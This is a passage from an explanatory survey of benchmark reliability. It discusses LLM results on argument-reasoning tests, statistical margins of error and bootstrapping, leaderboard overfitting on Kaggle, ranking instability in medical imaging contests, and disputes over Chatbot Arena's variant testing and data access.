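| Qwen3-32B | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |

Llama's accuracy of 0.908 is about the same as that of people with extensive training. The low scores for step-by-step reasoning are weak evidence of the models' ability. Ajjour and colleagues allowed only 300 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, and assigned a random answer whenever a model didn't finish. Across the five tasks on argument reasoning, Qwen ran out of tokens on 78% of the problems. Llama sometimes didn't follow the required answer format, which made its answers harder to extract.

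These results are better evidence of comprehension than BERT's 77% was. The models had no training on the task in this experiment, and they could hardly have learned from four examples which words tend to mark the right answer. Contamination is a more serious concern, since the problems and answers have been public since 2018. Ajjour and colleagues give no scores for the adversarial version, which has also been public since 2019. New arguments with reversed copies would be a more convincing test.

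Even if Llama's score is sound, the ability seems narrow. With four examples, Llama scored only 0.514 when it had to say which of 13 fallacies a sentence contained, and 0.079 when it had to find and label the fallacies in political debates. Lower scores are to be expected on these tasks, because they have more possible answers and the second also requires the exact boundaries of each passage. Still, a high score for choosing between two warrants doesn't imply skill at analysing arguments in general.

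ART, a newer and harder test, uses real arguments. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) removed one or more parts from arguments that experts had already analysed and asked models to choose the missing part from five options. The wrong options came from elsewhere in the same text. On questions about chains of reasoning, GPT-4o scored 53.6% for transcripts of a British political debate programme and 90.5% for scientific papers.

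The scientific papers contained 324 argument parts on average and the debate texts only 15, so the wrong options for a paper were more often about a different subject. A model could reject them by topic without following the argument, which is a different shortcut from BERT's. The gap in GPT-4o's scores therefore probably doesn't mean that it understands science better than politics.

Gemechu and colleagues conclude that language models are not capable of understanding the structure of arguments. The models' low scores don't establish that, and neither did BERT's failure. On one of the hardest question types, which requires two separate premises, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42.0% and GPT-4o 32.2%, so the result depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 4% on one group of questions about student essays, where guessing would give about 20%. A score that far below chance may mean that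 the model kept choosing the same option or didn't answer in the required form. Some answers marked wrong may also be defensible, because the experts who analysed the arguments did not fully agree. Their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

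## Kaggle, medical imaging and Chatbot Arena: how far a ranking can be trusted

A test without shortcuts can still rank systems in the wrong order. Any test set is a sample of the questions the organisers could have asked, and another sample would have given each system a slightly different score. Teams that submit many runs can benefit from these differences, deliberately or by accident. Studies of Kaggle contests, medical imaging contests and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard have reached very different results on how much this matters in practice.

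### The margin of error

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is the typical distance between this score and the accuracy the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy p on n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run accuracy, so the margin of error is 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

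| Test questions | Margin of error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

These margins are too wide for comparing two systems on the same test, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The comparison depends on the questions that only one of the systems gets right. Suppose system A scores 82% and system B 80%:

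| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 70 |

The paired bootstrap, which Gowda used to compare compressed translation models, estimates how easily the order could change:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some questions will come up several times and about 37% not at all.
2. Score both systems on this new set and record the difference.
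3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Count how often A is ahead, and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Here A would be ahead in about 91% of the resamples and behind in about 7%. The middle 95% of the differences would run from roughly −0.8 to +4.8 points, so chance could explain A's lead. If the systems had the same scores but disagreed on 150 questions instead of 50, A would be ahead in only about 78% of the resamples.

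The bootstrap estimates uncertainty only for questions like those in the test, so it could not have shown that EvaHan's top four teams in 2024 would finish in reverse order on a different book.

### The best of several runs

If a team submits several equally good runs, their scores will differ by chance, and the best score will usually be higher than the system's long-run accuracy. With ten independent runs, it is higher by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The last column applies this to a 500-question test and systems that are 80% accurate.

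| Equally good runs | Average advantage of the best, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |

Real runs gain less because they answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. If the scores of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For systems A and B, ρ is about 0.68, so ten runs this similar would gain about 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

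The table also applies to a contest in which 100 equally good teams submit one run each. The winner will be the team with the most luck, so its score will overstate what its system can do. Scoring the winning run on fresh questions removes this bias, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another.

### Learning from the leaderboard

Teams can gain much more if they use each score to design the next run. For example, a team that knows nothing about the subject of a test with 500 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 sets of random guesses. Some would score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The team could then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The combined entry would score about 64% on this test but 50% on any other, because it is overfitted to these questions.

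As in the ARC Prize, Kaggle decides its final rankings on private test items and shows teams only their scores on a separate public set during the contest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that this leaves the public leaderboard open to overfitting, which Kaggle limits mainly by restricting how often teams can submit. They proposed an algorithm, also called the Ladder, that publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one point, it works like this:

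| Run | Actual error rate | Required for a new score | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 19.2% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |

The Ladder rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. If a run doesn't improve on the team's old score by the margin, the team sees the old score again. The guessing team could therefore no longer tell which sets were slightly better than chance. With a one-point margin, the Ladder can publish a new score only about a hundred times, however many runs a team submits, so the team learns little from its scores.

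Blum and Hardt prove that for k runs and n test items, the error in the published best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow in proportion to √k. Blum and Hardt's bound is loose because it covers every possible strategy. For 1,000 runs and 10,000 test items, it guarantees only that the error is no more than about 16 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin.

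In practice the Ladder did much better than that. When Blum and Hardt attacked both the Ladder and Kaggle's method with submissions designed to create as much bias as possible, Kaggle's public scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. On the real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the two methods produced nearly the same leaderboard, because little overfitting had occurred. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later reported that the Ladder can itself allow severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

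### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked how often such overfitting happens by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had mostly been fitting the public questions, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

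Public and private scores generally rose together. Across the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had a likely explanation other than overfitting to the public test items. One had only 90 public test items, and two had private sets of only 100 and 209 items. Another had about 4,000 items recorded from just seven people, so it contained much less independent evidence than its size suggests. In the fifth, the split between public and private items wasn't random.

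Using a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of mild overfitting. They calculated how large the gaps would be if they came only from dividing the items at random. Many contests had more large gaps than expected, most often among the top 10% of submissions and least often among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

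Large test sets are probably much of the reason. The four accuracy contests with the most submissions had between 3,171 and more than 500,000 public items, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items in total as a reasonable minimum. Many teams also used the same software libraries, and repeated attempts yield less when the models are similar. Unlike the guessing team, competitors were trying to solve the problem, and they apparently found real improvements easier to make than lucky ones.

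When many teams are close together, small gaps in score can still change the ranking a lot, so Roelofs and colleagues did not treat changes in rank as evidence of overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. The public leader fell to eighth place on the private data. Overfitting is a likely cause, because that team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. In a bootstrap analysis, the eventual winner's first place was solid. Second and third could have changed places, but both were clearly ahead of fourth.

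A run can also fall in rank because the private set is small. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a document-search leaderboard, the top public run ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, when scored on private queries. The private set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public set, so the drop is weak evidence of overfitting.

Kaggle's public and private test items usually come from the same source, so agreement between public and private scores is weak evidence that a ranking will hold on other tasks. In the NeurIPS efficiency challenge, where the hidden tasks differed in kind from the public ones, public scores barely predicted hidden scores.

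### Medical imaging: few cases and many possible rules

Rankings in medical imaging contests are much less secure. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 contests held up to 2016, with 549 tasks in total. The median task had 20 test cases. A case is often a whole 3D scan, which gives more information than a single right or wrong answer, but 20 cases are still a small sample of patients.

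Most tasks involved segmentation, which means outlining something in an image, such as an organ or a tumour. Maier-Hein and colleagues recalculated the rankings for 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, using three measures. The Dice coefficient is the F1 score calculated over pixels. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. HD95 is a variant of the Hausdorff distance that ignores the largest 5% of distances.

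| Measure | Tasks whose winner was stable under resampling of test cases | Pairs of annotators that produced different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 21% | 15% |
| Hausdorff distance | 11% | 46% |
| HD95 | 9% | 62% |

Maier-Hein and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples per task, and even a fairly clear winner will lose some of them, so the middle column doesn't mean that four in five winners were undeserving. In one task, though, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which single case the organisers left out.

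The annotator figures are weaker evidence because only four tasks had separate results for different annotators, and ten of the 13 annotator pairs came from a single task with five annotators. The percentages also count any change in the ranking, not just a change of winner.

Maier-Hein and colleagues give rank correlations and examples for the effect of the choice of metric and aggregation rule, but they don't report how often that choice changed the winner. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by Hausdorff distance ranked first by HD95. A few stray pixels far from the organ can greatly increase the ordinary Hausdorff distance while barely changing HD95.

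A small invented example shows how the aggregation rule can decide the result:

| Dice coefficient | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Case 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Cases won | 2 | 1 |

B wins if the organisers rank the systems by mean score, but A wins if they use the median or rank the systems on each case and then combine the ranks. A hospital that wants to avoid serious failures would prefer B. In the real contests, changing the ranking method sometimes changed almost every team's position. Rankings were more stable under resampling when the organisers averaged each system's scores before ranking, although a stable ranking can still reward the wrong qualities.

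System A could also win by the mean if it submitted nothing for case 3 and the organisers ignored missing results, since its mean would then be 0.90. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 82% of tasks had no stated rule on missing results. In their recalculation, a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms could have come first by leaving out their worst cases. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way.

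Readers often couldn't have spotted such problems, because organisers reported only 62% of the details needed to interpret the median task. For 85% of tasks, they didn't say whether teams could add their own training data. A later paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, cites an analysis of 138 contests which found that the organisers of three had unknowingly counted the same metric twice under different names.

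### Chatbot Arena: choosing the best variant

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no fixed test set. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

In Chatbot Arena's published scores, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a decisive vote. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes, and an 11-point lead about 51.6%.

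*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, or "battles", involving 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. In the period before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private variants on Arena and Google had ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena, and they disclose this.

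The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* of the advantage from testing several variants is unconvincing. The paper puts the advantage at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of this size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high.

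Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly replies that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap, but this is also consistent with the researchers' argument. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company could have gained four places by publishing the copy that happened to score higher. The gain should fade as new votes come in.

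A company gains a more lasting advantage if users prefer one of its variants, because fresh votes won't remove that variant's lead. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though chance could also explain this gap. Arena considers testing variants useful because it helps companies find their best models. This is reasonable if Arena's users want what other users want, but a company can also tune a model to the taste of Arena's users. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

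### Unequal access to Arena's data

Companies also learn from the prompts and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

The two sides' figures for open models nearly agree once all models with public weights are included. Arena puts the share at 40.9% and criticises Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues give another 29.7% to models with public weights but more restricted licences or data, for a total of about 38.6%.

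To see what the data are worth, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract, and it is far too large to be chance. The experiment shows that Arena data help a model answer prompts of the same kind, but Arena points out that a language model did the judging, so the gain with human voters could be different. MMLU scores didn't improve, but exam questions are so different from chat that they are a poor test of whether the model got better at ordinary conversation.

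Past data is more useful because some prompts are repeated. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues also found that the operators had effectively retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort scores because prompts change over time. For example, a model that is weak in English but strong in Russian will be scored mostly on its English if it is retired before Russian prompts become common.

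### Arena's new rules

The operators have since addressed some of these complaints. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. Since September 2025, a model that its developer tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes. In their original reply, they promised a similar label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds a public list of retired models and requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

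Companies can still test several variants privately, receive the results and release only one. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena also still shares conversation data with companies whose unreleased models it tests. The new rules therefore reduce the benefit of luck but not of tuning a model to Arena's users.

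Arena now has a financial interest in these relationships. Its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

### The case for competitions

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that contests are the most rigorous way to evaluate generative AI. They all work or have worked at Kaggle, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their argument deserves attention.

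They were surprised by how little overfitting Roelofs and colleagues had found, and consider contamination the bigger danger for models trained on much of the internet. Every major language model they tested could describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's server. Under that rule, a published benchmark can't stay reliable, but a contest can give thousands of teams a new task at the same time, on machines without internet access, before anyone has had a chance to train on it.

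The strongest designs use answers that don't exist when entries close, so developers can't have seen them or trained a model on them. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes each entry for three months, then tests it on software problems reported in the meantime.

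Competitions can leak answers in other ways, as Sculley and colleagues show with Kaggle's own mistakes. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had lower numerical precision than the background, a tiny but detectable difference. Sculley and colleagues argue that with so many teams looking, somebody usually finds such faults quickly.

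Another objection is that a deadline shuts out better methods. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining Kaggle entries rarely improves much on the best ones, so contests already get nearly as much out of the data as their constraints allow. This may hold for the methods available at the time, but the winning score isn't a lasting limit, as the ARC Prize showed.

They also prefer contests to Arena because experts can design difficult tests, whereas an anonymous crowd asks whatever it likes. But the crowd can test new models all year, and its questions come from people using a chatbot, even if they aren't typical users.

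Good competition design prevents some of these problems better than others. New tasks largely prevent contamination, and a large private test set prevents most overfitting to the public leaderboard. If the organisers run the systems themselves and publish every final score, teams can't leave out difficult cases or hide poor results. Whether teams have equal access to data depends on the rules, since a contest with an open track can be as unequal as Arena.

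Chance can still affect who wins, and a lucky winner is more likely in a larger field. Announcing the metric and the aggregation rule in advance stops people from choosing whichever favours them, but another sensible rule might still have produced a different winner. Organisers can at least publish how certain each system's rank is, as WMT does by grouping systems into clusters. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software for this in medical imaging and similar contests.
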